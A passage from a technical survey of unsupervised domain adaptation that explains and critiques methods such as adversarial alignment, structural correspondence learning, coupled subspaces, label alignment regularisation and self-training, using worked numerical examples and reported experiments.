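Johansson and colleagues argue that matching the two distributions is often stricter than necessary. Suppose the source hospital treats patients of all ages and the target hospital treats only older ones. The source contains examples of every kind of target patient, so a model trained on it may need no adaptation. Aligning the two distributions would require a representation in which the target's older patients look like the source's patients of all ages.

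Their alternative bound has three terms:

target error ≤ weighted source error + lack of support + information loss.

The weighted source error uses importance weights where the source density is at least some threshold ε, and weights of 1 elsewhere. The lack of support adds up the excess target probability in regions where the source density is below ε and the target density is higher. It is 0 for the two hospitals if the source has enough older patients. The information loss is the extra target error that arises when the representation relates to the label differently in the two domains. It is 0 if the original inputs can be recovered from the representation, but measuring it requires target labels.

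If we keep both features in the two-cluster problem, every target input lies outside the source, so the lack of support is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. With x1 alone, the lack of support is 0 and all the importance weights are 1. The information loss is also 0, because x1 relates to the label in the same way in both domains. The bound is then 30.9%, which is exactly the target error. This is much better than 0.93, but it doesn't show that another representation would allow a target error of 2.0%.

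Johansson and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the domains only where the source has too few examples. They also suggest a reconstruction loss, which trains the network to recover its inputs from the representation and so discourages it from deleting features. *LFreeDA* (2025), a method for detecting Windows malware, combines adversarial training with a reconstruction loss.

A reconstruction loss could keep x2 in the representation, so a joint error of 0.33 would still be possible, but it would not train the label predictor to use x2.

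### When alignment helps

Alignment works well when the features that distinguish the domains are irrelevant to the label or misleading about it, and the remaining features are enough to predict it. Suppose the classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them is adapted to target photographs that all show a desert. Grass then helps to identify the domain, so adversarial training discourages the network from using it. The animal's shape is much the same in both domains and still predicts the label, so removing grass from the representation could push the network to learn shape instead.

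*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes a similar effect in robots that follow spoken or written instructions. The robot's control policy can learn to choose its task from visual cues and ignore the instruction. The researchers trained an auxiliary classifier to predict a selected attribute from the visual representation and used gradient reversal to make that prediction harder. The visual cues remained somewhat useful to the classifier, but they changed constantly, which was enough to make the policy rely on the instruction.

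In both cases, the neglected feature predicted the label in the source, but it was redundant because a simpler feature did too. The model could therefore learn from the source labels how to use the neglected feature once the simpler one was less available.

*Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that adversarial alignment can harm transfer when suppressing differences between domains distorts useful features. In object detection, methods may align features that don't matter. According to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), researchers have argued that the background often dominates when a method aligns whole images, because objects take up only a small part of each one.

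Adversarial training may also remove less information than it appears to. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a separate classifier trained afterwards could still recover attributes that adversarial training was meant to hide. A missing direction might also survive, though the label predictor would still not use it.

### A benchmark with empty target features

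In *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) compared DANN, CORAL and importance weighting on 6,968 mass shootings from four US databases. The task was to classify an incident's severity from features such as venue type and the perpetrator's age. They trained on three databases and tested on the fourth. The hardest test was the Gun Violence Archive, which records five of the features, including age and venue type, as "Unknown" for every incident.

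Without adaptation, a standard model found none of the most severe incidents in the archive, but between 79% and 95% of them in each of the other three databases. Importance weighting and CORAL also found none in the archive, and both did much worse than the standard model on the other databases. DANN was the only method tested that transferred any signal to the archive, where it found 28% of the most severe incidents on average (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

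That signal was very weak, since only about 2 in 1,000 of the incidents that DANN flagged as most severe were. Depending on the definition, only 2 or 11 of the archive's incidents (0.3 or 1.8 in 1,000) belong to the most severe class. DANN was also a neural network, while the other two methods used boosted decision trees, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

DANN may have achieved its result simply by learning to ignore the features that the archive lacks, as another of Sharma and Sharma's experiments suggests. They replaced the five features with "Unknown" in all four databases and retrained the standard model without adaptation. The model then found 75% of the most severe incidents in the archive, but only by flagging nearly everything, and again only about 2 in 1,000 of its flags were correct.

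Ignoring these features does little harm in the archive because they are constant there. This is the reverse of a missing direction. The benchmark is therefore evidence that adversarial training can make a model depend less on features that the target lacks, but it does not test whether adversarial training can recover a feature that the source lacks.

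## Linking new features to familiar ones through co-occurrence

Reviewers of kitchen products who write "a breeze" also tend to write "excellent" and "highly recommended", which book reviewers use too. Structural correspondence learning (SCL) uses this co-occurrence to give "a breeze" a weight, even though no labelled review contains the phrase.

### Structural correspondence learning

*Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) introduced the method for part-of-speech tagging. The source was the Wall Street Journal, and the target was MEDLINE, a database of biomedical abstracts. A tagger trained on the newspaper mistook the noun "signal" for an adjective in the phrase "with normal signal transduction". But elsewhere in the abstracts, "signal" comes right before "required", "from" and "for". In the newspaper, words such as "investment"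 and "jail" appear in the same position, and a tagger can learn from the source labels that they are nouns.

"The next word is 'required'" is an example of a pivot feature, one that is frequent in both domains and relates to the label in the same way in both. SCL uses pivots in four steps:

1. Choose the pivots. For tagging, Blitzer and colleagues used words that occur more than 50 times in each domain.
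2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier on unlabelled text from both domains to predict whether the pivot is present, using the other features. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to annotate anything.
3. Put the weights of all these classifiers into a matrix, with one column per pivot, and compute its singular value decomposition (SVD). This finds the main directions of the matrix, much as the principal directions summarise a cloud of points. Each direction is a weighted combination of the original features, and its value for a given input becomes a new, shared feature.
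4. Train the final classifier on the source labels, using both the original and the shared features, and apply it to the target.

The pivots also have to be varied. Words such as "the" and "a" are frequent in any English text, but on their own they would not help distinguish nouns from adjectives.

A phrase like "a breeze" enters the model in the second step. The labelled book reviews cannot change its weight, but the unlabelled kitchen reviews contain it, so the pivot classifiers can learn a weight for it.

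Suppose the only pivot is "excellent". Its classifier gives a weight of 0.6 to "fascinating", which occurs only in book reviews, and 0.8 to "a breeze", which occurs only in kitchen reviews. The shared feature is 0.6 for a book review with "fascinating" and 0.8 for a kitchen review with "a breeze". If training on the source labels gives the shared feature a positive weight, the model treats "a breeze" as praise.

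The shared feature's effect depends on its scale. In book reviews, the shared feature equals 0.6 times "fascinating", so the two are redundant. If "fascinating" adds 1 star, the minimum-norm solution gives the original feature a weight of 0.74 and the shared one 0.44, so "a breeze" adds only 0.35 stars. Multiplying the shared feature by 5 before training raises this to 1.2 stars.

Blitzer and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. SCL builds on an earlier semi-supervised method, and they could not reproduce that method's results until they enlarged the shared features. They used held-out source data to choose a total size five times that of the original features. Held-out source data could not have guided that choice in the invented example, because every way of dividing the effect between the two features gives the same predictions for book reviews.

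On the tagging task, one of the learned directions separated nouns from adjectives in both domains, with words such as "investors" from the newspaper and "receptors" from the abstracts on one side and words such as "political" and "metastatic" on the other. With about 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences, SCL raised accuracy on the abstracts from 87.9% to 88.9%. Accuracy on words unknown to the tagger, almost a quarter of the test, rose from 68.4% to 72.0%. The earlier method reached 70.9% on these words using unlabelled text from the abstracts alone, so most of the gain on them did not depend on comparing the two domains' text.

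Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007) extended SCL to product reviews in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*. They also required pivots to have high mutual information with the source label, because many words that are frequent in all reviews express no opinion. Their version removed an average of 46% of the error due to the change of domain, compared with a model trained only on source labels.

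### The assumptions behind coupled subspaces

SCL came without a proof that its weights for new features are correct. In their 2011 paper on coupled subspaces, Blitzer and colleagues gave two assumptions under which such weights can be correct:

1. A single set of weights β gives the expected label in both domains, so E[y | x] = β · x.
2. Each domain d has a projection Π_d and weights β_d such that E[y | x] = β_d · (Π_d x).

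A projection keeps the part of an input that lies along certain directions and discards the rest. The second assumption therefore means that the part kept contains everything needed to predict the label, even though there are usually far fewer directions than features. The developer must also be able to find these directions from unlabelled data.

Every input then splits into three parts:

x = x_shared + x_source + x_target.

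The shared part lies in directions that both domains use, and the other two parts lie in directions that only one of them uses. A book review has no target-only part, and a kitchen review has no source-only part. The coupled model predicts

w_t · (Π_t x) + w_s · (Π_s x_source),

and learns both sets of weights, w_t and w_s, from labelled source data. Because the first term applies the target's projection even to book reviews, the weights it learns there also cover kitchen phrases. The second term is zero for kitchen reviews, but it is still needed in training. Without it, the weights on shared phrases would absorb part of the effect of book-only phrases such as "fascinating". Discarding source-only features never helped in any of the experiments.

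Blitzer and colleagues illustrate this with the phrases "don't buy", which occurs in both domains, and "works well", which occurs only in the target. Let x1 be 1 if a review contains "don't buy" and x2 be 1 if it contains "works well". Suppose the unlabelled target reviews couple "works well" with the negative of "don't buy", so that the projection keeps only the difference x2 − x1. Under the second assumption, the effect of the two phrases must then have the form

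c × (x2 − x1)

for some number c. In the source, x2 is always 0, so this reduces to −c × x1. If the source labels give "don't buy" a weight of −1, then c is 1 and "works well" gets a weight of +1, although no labelled review contains it.

The size of this weight also depends on the unlabelled data. If the projection kept 2x2 − x1 instead, the same source labels would give "works well" a weight of +2. The assumption is also stronger than it may look, because it implies that a target review with both phrases has the same expected rating as an otherwise identical review with neither (x2 − x1 is 0 in both cases).

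### Estimating the projections

To find the projections, Blitzer and colleagues go through the following steps separately for each domain:

1. Divide the features into two groups, called views. For reviews, they split the features at random. For tagging, one view describes the current word and the other its neighbours.
2. Choose 1,000 representative features from each view, and compute their correlations with all the features in the other view.
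3. Compute the SVD of each of the two tables of correlations and keep the top directions. For reviews, they used a 100-dimensional representation.

Two features from the same view contribute to the same direction if they correlate with the same features in the other view. For example, "works well" and "don't buy" get opposite signs if "excellent" often appears with the first but rarely with the second.

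The two-cluster problem is too small for this procedure, because with x1 in one view and x2 in the other, neither view has two features to couple. Suppose the target also has a third feature, x3 = y + noise, again with a noise variance of 1. We can then put x3 in one view and both x1 and x2 in the other. The correlation with x3 is 0.32 for x1 and 0.63 for x2, so the projection keeps the combination x1 + 2x2. In the source this combination equals x1, and training on the source labels gives it a positive weight. The resulting rule, the sign of x1 + 2x2, is wrong on 2.2% of target inputs, compared with 30.9% for x1 alone and 2.0% for the best rule that uses x1 and x2.

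Unlike this procedure, SCL learns one projection from the pooled text of both domains and uses only shared features as representatives. According to Blitzer and colleagues, SCL can do better when the domains have a lot in common, because separate projections may ignore some shared directions. Coupled subspaces can do better when the domains have little in common.

Nothing so far guarantees that the discarded directions are irrelevant to the label. *Zero-Shot Domain Adaptation* (Blitzer, Foster and Kakade, 2009), an earlier version of the theory, cites two conditions, either of which makes them irrelevant. The first is that the two views are independent of each other once the label is known. The second is that they are redundant, which roughly means that each view alone predicts the label about as well as both together. Real reviews only approximate these conditions. For example, "coffee"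 and "filter" would occur together even among reviews with the same rating.

### Perfect transfer and the finite-sample bound

The perfect-transfer theorem assumes unlimited source data. If the shared directions, after the target's projection, span everything that the projection keeps from the target as a whole, then any weights that are optimal for the coupled model on the source are also optimal on the target. The "works well" example meets this condition because the projection keeps a single direction and "don't buy" has a component along it.

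The 2009 version also covers cases in which the condition fails. If the projection keeps 100 directions and the shared features reach only 90 of them, the source labels determine the target weights in those 90 directions and leave 10 open. Blitzer and colleagues state without proof that the two assumptions cannot narrow this down further, because any weights that agree with the source on the 90 directions are optimal in some world that satisfies both assumptions and has the same target inputs. This generalizes the earlier two-world argument. In the regression with y = x1 + x2 + noise, the two features are independent in the target, so unlabelled data give no reason to merge them into one direction. The projection has to keep both, but the shared feature reaches only one, so the weight on x2 remains open.

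With limited source data, the accuracy also depends on how much the source varies along the directions that the projection keeps. Let n be the number of training examples and let the label noise have variance at most 1. Blitzer and colleagues prove that the average target excess risk, for a given set of training inputs, is at most

(1/n) × (1/λ_1 + 1/λ_2 + …).

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the average of (Π_t x)(Π_t x)ᵀ over the training inputs. They measure how much the projected training inputs vary in each direction, on a scale where the target's average square is 1. Each 1/λ_i is therefore much like the earlier ratio of target variance to source variance, but for the projected inputs. "Works well" doesn't vary in the source, so its own ratio would be infinite, but the combined direction x2 − x1 does vary there because "don't buy" does.

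Suppose 30% of kitchen reviews contain "works well", 10% contain "don't buy" and none contain both. The average square of x2 − x1 is then 0.4. If 10% of book reviews contain "don't buy", the average square in the source is 0.1, so λ is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the bound is 4/n. With 1,000 book reviews, the excess risk is at most 0.004. If only 1 book review in 1,000 contains "don't buy", λ falls to 0.0025 and the bound rises to 0.4. A rare pivot is nearly as bad as a rare feature, because the model must learn the weight of the whole direction from a handful of reviews.

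If any λ is 0, the bound is infinite. Blitzer and colleagues mention that one could replace the infinite term with a bias term that depends on the true weights.

Their bound relies on the two assumptions, which unlabelled data cannot confirm. Unlike the bound behind domain alignment, it contains no measure of divergence between the domains. A feature that occurs only in the target makes the domains easy to tell apart but does not prevent perfect transfer.

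### Experiments with reviews and part-of-speech tags

Blitzer and colleagues predicted star ratings for Amazon books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, which gave 12 pairs of source and target. Trained with only source labels, the coupled model never did worse than a model without adaptation. The gains were clearest in the eight pairs with little shared vocabulary, such as books and kitchen appliances. In these pairs, the two models' error bars (the standard deviation over ten random draws of the data) did not overlap. An importance weighting method gave no consistent improvement on the same reviews.

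The coupled model also improved part-of-speech tagging in both directions between the Wall Street Journal and biomedical abstracts. Its error when adapting from the newspaper to the abstracts was still much higher than that of the original 2006 SCL tagger. Blitzer and colleagues attribute this to the older tagger's richer features, which included a window of five words instead of three.

The coupled model did use features that the source lacks. On average, they held 9.5% of its squared weight for reviews and 32% for tagging, compared with 0% for the unadapted model. When the model was trained on book reviews, the kitchen phrases with the most positive weights included "super easy", "works great" and "dishwasher", and those with the most negative included "broke", "bad quality" and "coffeemaker". Most of these are sensible, but "coffeemaker" names a product and expresses no opinion, so its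 weight probably reflects which products kitchen reviewers complained about. The shares of squared weight do not show how much the new features improved the predictions, since a large weight can be wrong.

They also tested the two assumptions, by comparing a model that had to satisfy each one with a model that did not:

| Assumption | Test | Error with the assumption | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
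| One set of weights for both domains | Books, trained together with kitchen reviews | 1.38 | 1.35 |
| One set of weights for both domains | Wall Street Journal tagging | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| The projection keeps what predicts the label | Electronics reviews | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| The projection keeps what predicts the label | Wall Street Journal tagging | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The losses on reviews are small, but in tagging the projection led to about 30% more errors, which Blitzer and colleagues call a minor violation. The test of the first assumption is also easier to pass than it looks, because a kitchen phrase that never occurs in book reviews can take any weight without affecting predictions about books. The test therefore mainly checks whether the shared phrases have similar effects in both domains, and it requires target labels.

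To use labelled target data in the same model, the developer only has to add them to the training set, where they raise the smallest λs the most. In the example where 1 book review in 1,000 contains "don't buy", adding 50 typical labelled kitchen reviews to the 1,000 book reviews lowers the bound from 0.4 to about 0.02. In the experiments, the coupled model continued to outperform the unadapted one as the number of target labels grew. For tagging, it also beat a model trained on all the available target labels and no source data.

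The 2006 study found similar benefits when Blitzer and colleagues trained a tagger on 500 labelled sentences from the abstracts and gave it the predictions of a newspaper tagger as extra features. Accuracy was 94.5% without the newspaper tagger, 95.6% with an ordinary one and 96.1% with one that used SCL. When the newspaper taggers had only 1,000 training sentences, the ordinary one added nothing, while the SCL version still raised accuracy to 95.0%.

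### When the links mislead

Words can occur together for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose many kitchen reviewers write "works well, but don't buy it at this price" and give four stars. The two phrases may then correlate positively, so the projection keeps x2 + x1. The source weight of −1 on "don't buy" then also gives "works well" a weight of −1. If the correct weight is +1, the prediction for a review with "works well" alone is off by 2 stars, and the squared error is 4. An unadapted model, with a weight of 0, would have a squared error of 1. A wrong link can therefore be worse than no link, and neither the source labels nor the unlabelled reviews would reveal the mistake.

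A pivot can also change its meaning between domains. In *A Comparative Study of Pivot Selection Strategies for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Cui, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues give the example of "lightweight", which is praise for a laptop but criticism of a film. This violates the first assumption of the coupled model. In SCL, the error can spread to words that co-occur with the pivot. If film reviewers use "lightweight" alongside "forgettable", a model trained on electronics may treat "forgettable" as praise too.

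Developers choose pivots partly to avoid such words, but the available criteria cannot reliably detect them. The simplest ranks features by their frequency in whichever domain uses them less. Others measure how strongly a feature is associated with positive or negative labels in the source domain. Cui and colleagues compared several criteria and found that those using source labels generally gave better results than those using only unlabelled data, though none was best for every pair of domains. For example, "lightweight" predicts good ratings in electronics reviews, which makes it look like an excellent pivot, but the source labels contain no evidence about what it means in a film review.

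If the target domain uses different labels, a feature's high mutual information with the source label may not be relevant. *DILBERT* (Lekhtman, Ziser and Reichart, 2021) studied programs that find which aspects of a product a review discusses. A word that helps identify comments about food in restaurant reviews is little help in identifying the aspects of a laptop. Instead of pivots, they used the names of the categories in both domains, and trained a language model to fill in hidden words similar in meaning to those names. On average, this beat the strongest earlier method by more than 5 percentage points. It requires extra information about the target, since someone has to supply the list of categories.

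Some features have no link to the shared vocabulary. For example, "leaking" may occur mostly with "countertop" and "seal", which book reviewers do not use either. The pivot classifiers then give it little weight, and the final model mostly ignores it, as an unadapted model would. If the two domains share no features, as with reviews in two languages, the link has to come from an outside source such as a bilingual dictionary.

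### Neural networks that predict pivots

The original SCL combines features linearly. Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, replaced its separate pivot classifiers and SVD with a single network. The network compresses a review's non-pivot features into a hidden layer of 100 to 500 units and uses this layer to predict which pivots the review contains. They trained the network on unlabelled text from both domains. They then added the hidden layer's values to the original features and trained an ordinary classifier on the source labels.

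A second version also uses the pivots' meanings. In the basic network, "great" and "excellent" are unrelated outputs, although they express nearly the same opinion. The second version represents each pivot by a fixed word embedding, a list of numbers learned from text so that words with similar uses have similar lists. Reviews with similar pivots then tend to get similar hidden-layer values.

The table gives average accuracy for the 12 pairs of Amazon products and for four tests with blog sentences as the target. One of the comparison methods combines an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs, with the adversarial training from DANN.

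| Method | Amazon to Amazon | Amazon to blogs |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.1% | 65.2% |
| SCL | 74.3% | 70.5% |
| Autoencoder with adversarial training | 76.1% | 71.6% |
| Neural pivot prediction | 77.0% | 71.8% |
| Neural pivot prediction with word embeddings | 78.1% | 76.9% |

SCL gained 1.2 points on the Amazon pairs here. This gain isn't directly comparable with the 46% reduction reported in 2007, which refers only to the part of the error caused by changing domains. Ziser and Reichart also used a different release of the data, in which most of the unlabelled reviews were positive.

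Word embeddings helped most with the blogs, where they raised the accuracy of the model trained on kitchen reviews from 74.7% to 84.1%. Ziser and Reichart learned the embeddings from the unlabelled text of the two domains, so this gain required no outside data.

### Pivots in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has already learned from large amounts of general text before the developer adapts it. Ben-David, Rabinovitz and Reichart (2020), in *PERL*, combined such a model with pivots. (This is Eyal Ben-David, whereas the impossibility theorems are by Shai Ben-David and colleagues.) They started from BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, and continued its training on unlabelled text from both domains with two changes:

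- The procedure hides pivots with a probability of 50% and other words with a probability of 10%, so the model gets more practice at predicting pivots from the words around them.
- For each hidden word, the model only has to decide whether it is a pivot and, if so, which one. There are between 100 and 500 pivots to choose from, instead of BERT's full vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces.

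They then froze the language model and trained a small classifier on top of it with the source labels. Across the 12 Amazon pairs, average accuracy was 80.2% for plain BERT, 84.1% for BERT after ordinary continued training on the same unlabelled text, and 86.9% for PERL. A version that also used the similarity between pivots reached 87.5%. The full set of 22 tests also included airline and film reviews, and one of the two PERL versions had the highest accuracy in 20 of them.

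Ben-David and colleagues also varied how they chose the pivots. The table shows accuracy for the four pairs they tested.

| Method | Books to electronics | Kitchen to DVDs | Electronics to kitchen | DVDs to books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 78.8% | 77.7% | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| Ordinary continued training | 84.2% | 79.8% | 89.2% | 84.1% |
| Pivots that predict the source label but are rare in the target | 76.2% | 76.4% | 84.9% | 83.7% |
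| Random frequent words as pivots | 79.7% | 76.8% | 85.5% | 81.7% |
| Pivots that are frequent in both domains and predict the source label | 87.0% | 84.6% | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| The same, but choosing by target labels | 88.9% | 85.6% | 91.5% | 86.7% |

The poor results in the third row fit the theory, since a pivot that rarely occurs in the target cannot link to words found only there. In three of the four pairs, these pivots made the model worse than plain BERT. The last row is an upper limit that a developer without target labels could not reach. It is less than 2 points above the standard choice in every pair, which suggests that pivots with changed meanings, like "lightweight", are not a major problem for product reviews. The gap could be wider for domains that differ more.

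PERL's gains do not all come from new target words. In moving from book reviews to electronics reviews, PERL reached 79.6% accuracy with continued training on source text alone, barely above plain BERT, and 86.9% with target text alone, as we would expect if the model was learning how electronics reviewers express themselves. But in moving from film reviews to electronics, source text alone raised accuracy from 75.4% to 84.4%, and target text alone did no better. PERL also helped without a change of domain. With 100 labelled film reviews for training and others for testing, it reached 81.6%, compared with 76.4% for ordinary continued training. Predicting pivots therefore seems to make opinions easier to detect in general, as well as linking new phrases to familiar ones.

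Research on cross-domain sentiment has since turned to much larger language models. *RoIt-XMASA* (2026), which introduces a collection of Romanian and Italian reviews, notes that models such as Llama and Qwen can classify sentiment without task-specific training, but often benefit from adaptation to specialised domains or less common languages. It also cites evidence that first training a model on unlabelled target text can improve its accuracy. Such training usually has no list of pivots, but when a model learns to predict words from their context, any familiar word near "a breeze" can act as one.

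It is less clear whether a special adaptation objective still helps. *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) keeps the pretrained network frozen to separate the effect of adaptation from changes in that network. For small networks, adding another training objective to two domain alignment methods reduced accuracy. That experiment concerns alignment, so it is not direct evidence against pivots. But PERL's advantage of about 3 points over ordinary continued training was measured on BERT, which is tiny by current standards. A larger model may already have learned from general text what "a breeze" means in a kitchen review, which would leave less for pivots to add.

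## Using the main directions and clusters of the target data

Structural correspondence learning needs many features that occur together, but the two-cluster problem has only two features. In that problem, x1 weakly predicts the label in both domains, while x2 is 0 in the source and strongly predicts the label in the target. A developer can still use the overall shape of the unlabelled target inputs, which form a long cloud made up of two overlapping clusters. Label alignment regularisation uses the cloud's long direction, and self-training uses the clusters.

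### Labels that follow the main directions

In many data sets, the labels vary mostly along the few directions in which the inputs vary most. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (Imani, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the label alignment property and bases an adaptation method on it.

To state the property exactly, let v_1, v_2, … be the principal directions of a data set, in order of decreasing variance. The coordinates of all the examples along v_i form a vector of length σ_i, and dividing it by σ_i gives a unit vector u_i. The labels, each +1 or −1, form a vector y. The product u_i · y measures how closely the labels follow direction i. The property holds with rank k if u_i · y = 0 for every i > k.

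Real data come close to this. Imani and colleagues counted the directions needed to capture all but 10% of the length of y, ignoring the part of y that no linear model can fit. Two of 580 directions were enough for the task of telling apart two handwritten digits from MNIST. The count was below 10 in seven of the ten tasks, but 40 for news articles and 231 out of 769 for the emotions in English sentences.

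The method follows from rewriting ordinary least squares. In terms of the principal directions, the squared error of a linear model with weights w is

Σ (σ_i (w · v_i) − u_i · y)² + constant.

If the property holds with rank k, each term after the first k is just σ_i² (w · v_i)². These terms penalise weight along the minor directions of the source. They contain no labels, so a developer can compute the same penalty for the target. Imani and colleagues remove the source's penalty and add the target's, which gives the objective

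Σ_{i ≤ k} (σ_i (w · v_i) − u_i · y)² + λ Σ_{i > k′} σ′_i² (w · v′_i)².

The primes mark quantities from the target, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. With two features and k = k′ = 1, each sum has one term, and both terms can be 0 at once:

- w · v′_2 = 0, so w = c v′_1 for some number c;
- w · v_1 = (u_1 · y)/σ_1, which determines c.

The solution therefore points along the target's leading direction for every λ, unless v_1 and v′_1 are orthogonal. The source labels determine only the solution's sign and length.

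In the two-cluster problem, v_1 is the x1 axis and v′_1 is the direction of x1 + 4x2. Least squares on the source gives x1 a weight of 0.4, so the method returns weights of 0.4 for x1 and 1.6 for x2. These weights give the best rule, with a target error of 2.0%.

The guarantee is weaker with more directions. Imani and colleagues prove that if k = k′ and the two sets of directions meet a mild condition, the solution lies within the target's top k directions. But it points in exactly the right direction only if the source weights and the best target weights agree up to a common factor along the source's top k directions.

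### When the leading direction misleads

Suppose the target has a third feature, x3, that is always 0 in the source. In the target, x3 has a variance of 9 and is unrelated to the label and the other features. The variance along x1 + 4x2 is only 5.25, so x3 becomes the direction with the most variance. With k′ = 1, the method then penalises everything that x1 and x2 contribute to the target predictions. For a given weight on x1, this contribution varies least if x2 gets −0.2 times that weight, because x2 rises with x1 and a weight of the opposite sign cancels part of the variation. The resulting rule, x1 − 0.2x2, is wrong on 46% of target inputs, compared with 30.9% for the unadapted model.

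Setting k′ = 2 would restore the 2.0% rule, but the variances alone give no reason to prefer 2 to 1. The error also depends on the units of measurement. If x2 were measured in units ten times as large, the leading direction would be almost the same as x1, with an error of 30.3%. Rescaling both features to a variance of 1 in the target, a common preparation step, gives the rule x1 + 0.5x2 and an error of 9.0%.

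The method can also get the sign wrong, because it assumes that the source's leading direction and the target's are less than 90° apart when both point towards class +1. In the two-cluster problem the angle is 76°. If x1 were −0.5y + noise in the target, the angle would be 104°. x1 and x2 would then be negatively correlated in the unlabelled inputs, the method would choose x1 − 4x2, and 98.0% of its answers would be wrong.

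In their own synthetic example, Imani and colleagues rotate the data by 45°, and the method classifies the target almost perfectly. Because the example has no label noise, a rotation beyond 90° would flip every label. A developer without target labels could not check the angle, since a cloud of points turned by 100° looks just like one turned by 80° the other way.

### Experiments with digits and sentences

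Imani and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and USPS, two collections of handwritten digits, and averaged the target accuracy over all 45 pairs of digits. In some tests they kept only a fraction of the source examples of one digit, so the classes were much more unequal in the source than in the target. They compared their linear method with DANN, which trains a network to make the two domains look alike.

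| Source and target | Linear model, unadapted | Label alignment | Network, unadapted | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 78.68% | 81.97% | 77.85% | 83.93% |
| MNIST to USPS | 83.84% | 88.96% | 84.88% | 86.69% |
| MNIST to USPS, one digit cut to 30% | 80.99% | 86.99% | 83.36% | 78.05% |
| MNIST to USPS, one digit cut to 20% | 79.47% | 84.84% | 72.84% | 64.20% |
| MNIST to USPS, one digit cut to 10% | 75.41% | 82.71% | 53.58% | 47.27% |

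Label alignment helped in every row, while DANN made the network worse whenever the classes were unequal. In the last row, DANN met its training objectives, since it still classified 95.3% of source examples correctly and its domain classifier did no better than chance. But when Imani and colleagues gave each target image the label of the nearest source image in DANN's representation, only 69.75% of the labels were correct. The network had placed many target digits next to source examples of the other digit.

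Imani and colleagues used 100 labelled target images to choose λ, k and k′, so the experiments were not fully unsupervised. They used the same labels to tune DANN, so the comparison is fair, but a developer with no target labels would not know which settings to use. The smallest value they tried for k and k′ was 8, so the simple argument for a single direction does not apply directly. The two collections also use mostly the same pixels, so this is not a clean test of a feature that the source lacks.

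They also trained on English sentences labelled by emotion and tested on nine other languages. Label alignment had the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in seven of the nine. The largest gain was for Chinese, from 4.48 to 65.10. The unadapted least squares model, which scored 4.48, found hardly any of the positive sentences. If half the sentences are positive, labelling them all positive scores 67, so a large gain in F1 can come from little more than a shifted threshold.

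Each language had its own pretrained network, so there was no obvious reason for an axis in one language to match the same axis in another. The 100 labelled target sentences used for tuning may have helped rule out settings that got the direction wrong, although Imani and colleagues found little benefit from training on those labels.

For product reviews, the main directions seem to be a poor guide. Shi and Sha (2012), in *Information-Theoretical Learning of Discriminative Clusters for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, projected reviews onto the target's principal directions and gave each target review the label of its nearest source neighbour. With books as the source and electronics as the target, accuracy was 63.6%, compared with 69.2% for a distance measure learned from source labels alone and 75.6% for structural correspondence learning. The three methods ranked in the same order on the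 other three pairs of products. This suggests that the largest differences between reviews have little to do with whether the reviewer was pleased, although it is not a test of label alignment regularisation.

Shi and Sha's own method instead assumes that each class forms a tight cluster in each domain, and that each target cluster lies nearest the source cluster of the same class. It learns a projection in which the labels of each target input's source neighbours mostly agree, and it penalises differences between the domains. It also rewards using all the labels, since putting every input in one class would produce perfect agreement. It reached 79.2% from books to electronics. In the two-cluster problem, the assumption about nearest clusters holds only narrowly, because the centre of each target cluster is 2 units from the right source centre and 2.24 from the wrong one.

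### Self-training

Self-training also relies on clusters, but it needs no special objective. The source-trained model labels the target inputs, and a new model trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. The new model can then relabel the inputs for another round of training.

In the two-cluster problem, the first pseudo-labels are the sign of x1, and 69.1% of them are correct. Fitting them by least squares lowers the error only from 30.9% to 29.7%, even with unlimited target data. x1 explains the pseudo-labels almost completely, so the new weight on x2 is only 0.017 times the weight on x1.

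Later rounds do better. If w is the current list of weights, scaled to length 1, the next round gives

new weights = b w + c (0.5, 2),

where b is positive and (0.5, 2) is the centre of the +1 cluster. The number c is also positive, provided that the current rule is right on more than half of the target. Each round therefore turns the weights towards the line between the clusters. In the first round b is 0.70 and c is only 0.006, but c grows as the pseudo-labels improve.

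| Round | Target error |
|---|---|
| 0 (unadapted) | 30.9% |
| 1 | 29.7% |
| 3 | 26.7% |
| 5 | 22.1% |
| 7 | 14.7% |
| 9 | 4.9% |
| 11 | 2.0% |

A developer who stopped after two or three rounds might conclude that self-training hardly works. With only 100 target inputs, the first round can also give x2 a weight with the wrong sign. That weight averages 0.012 with a standard error of 0.03, so it is negative in about a third of samples. The correlation between x1 and x2 is easy to detect in the same 100 inputs, but this way of fitting the pseudo-labels makes poor use of it.

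Keeping only the most confident pseudo-labels helps a little, though x1 still explains the ones that remain. If the developer discards all inputs with x1 between −2 and 2, the share of correct pseudo-labels rises to 91%, but only 7% of the inputs are left. One round of training on these inputs lowers the error to 28.9%.

Least squares self-training avoids two of the problems with label alignment. Its result doesn't depend on the units of x2, and with unlimited data the high-variance nuisance x3 keeps a weight of 0 because it is unrelated to the pseudo-labels. But if the first rule is wrong on more than half of the target, c is negative, and the rounds lead to the rule with every answer reversed. Self-training also follows the clusters when they are unrelated to the label, which increases the error.

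### Co-training and CODA

The slow start disappears if the developer trains a second model on x2 alone, still using the pseudo-labels from x1. This model cannot see x1, so it must predict the pseudo-labels from the information x2 carries about them. In a single round, it learns the rule "answer the sign of x2", which has an error of 2.3%. With 100 target inputs, the relevant average is more than three standard errors from zero, so its sign is almost always right.

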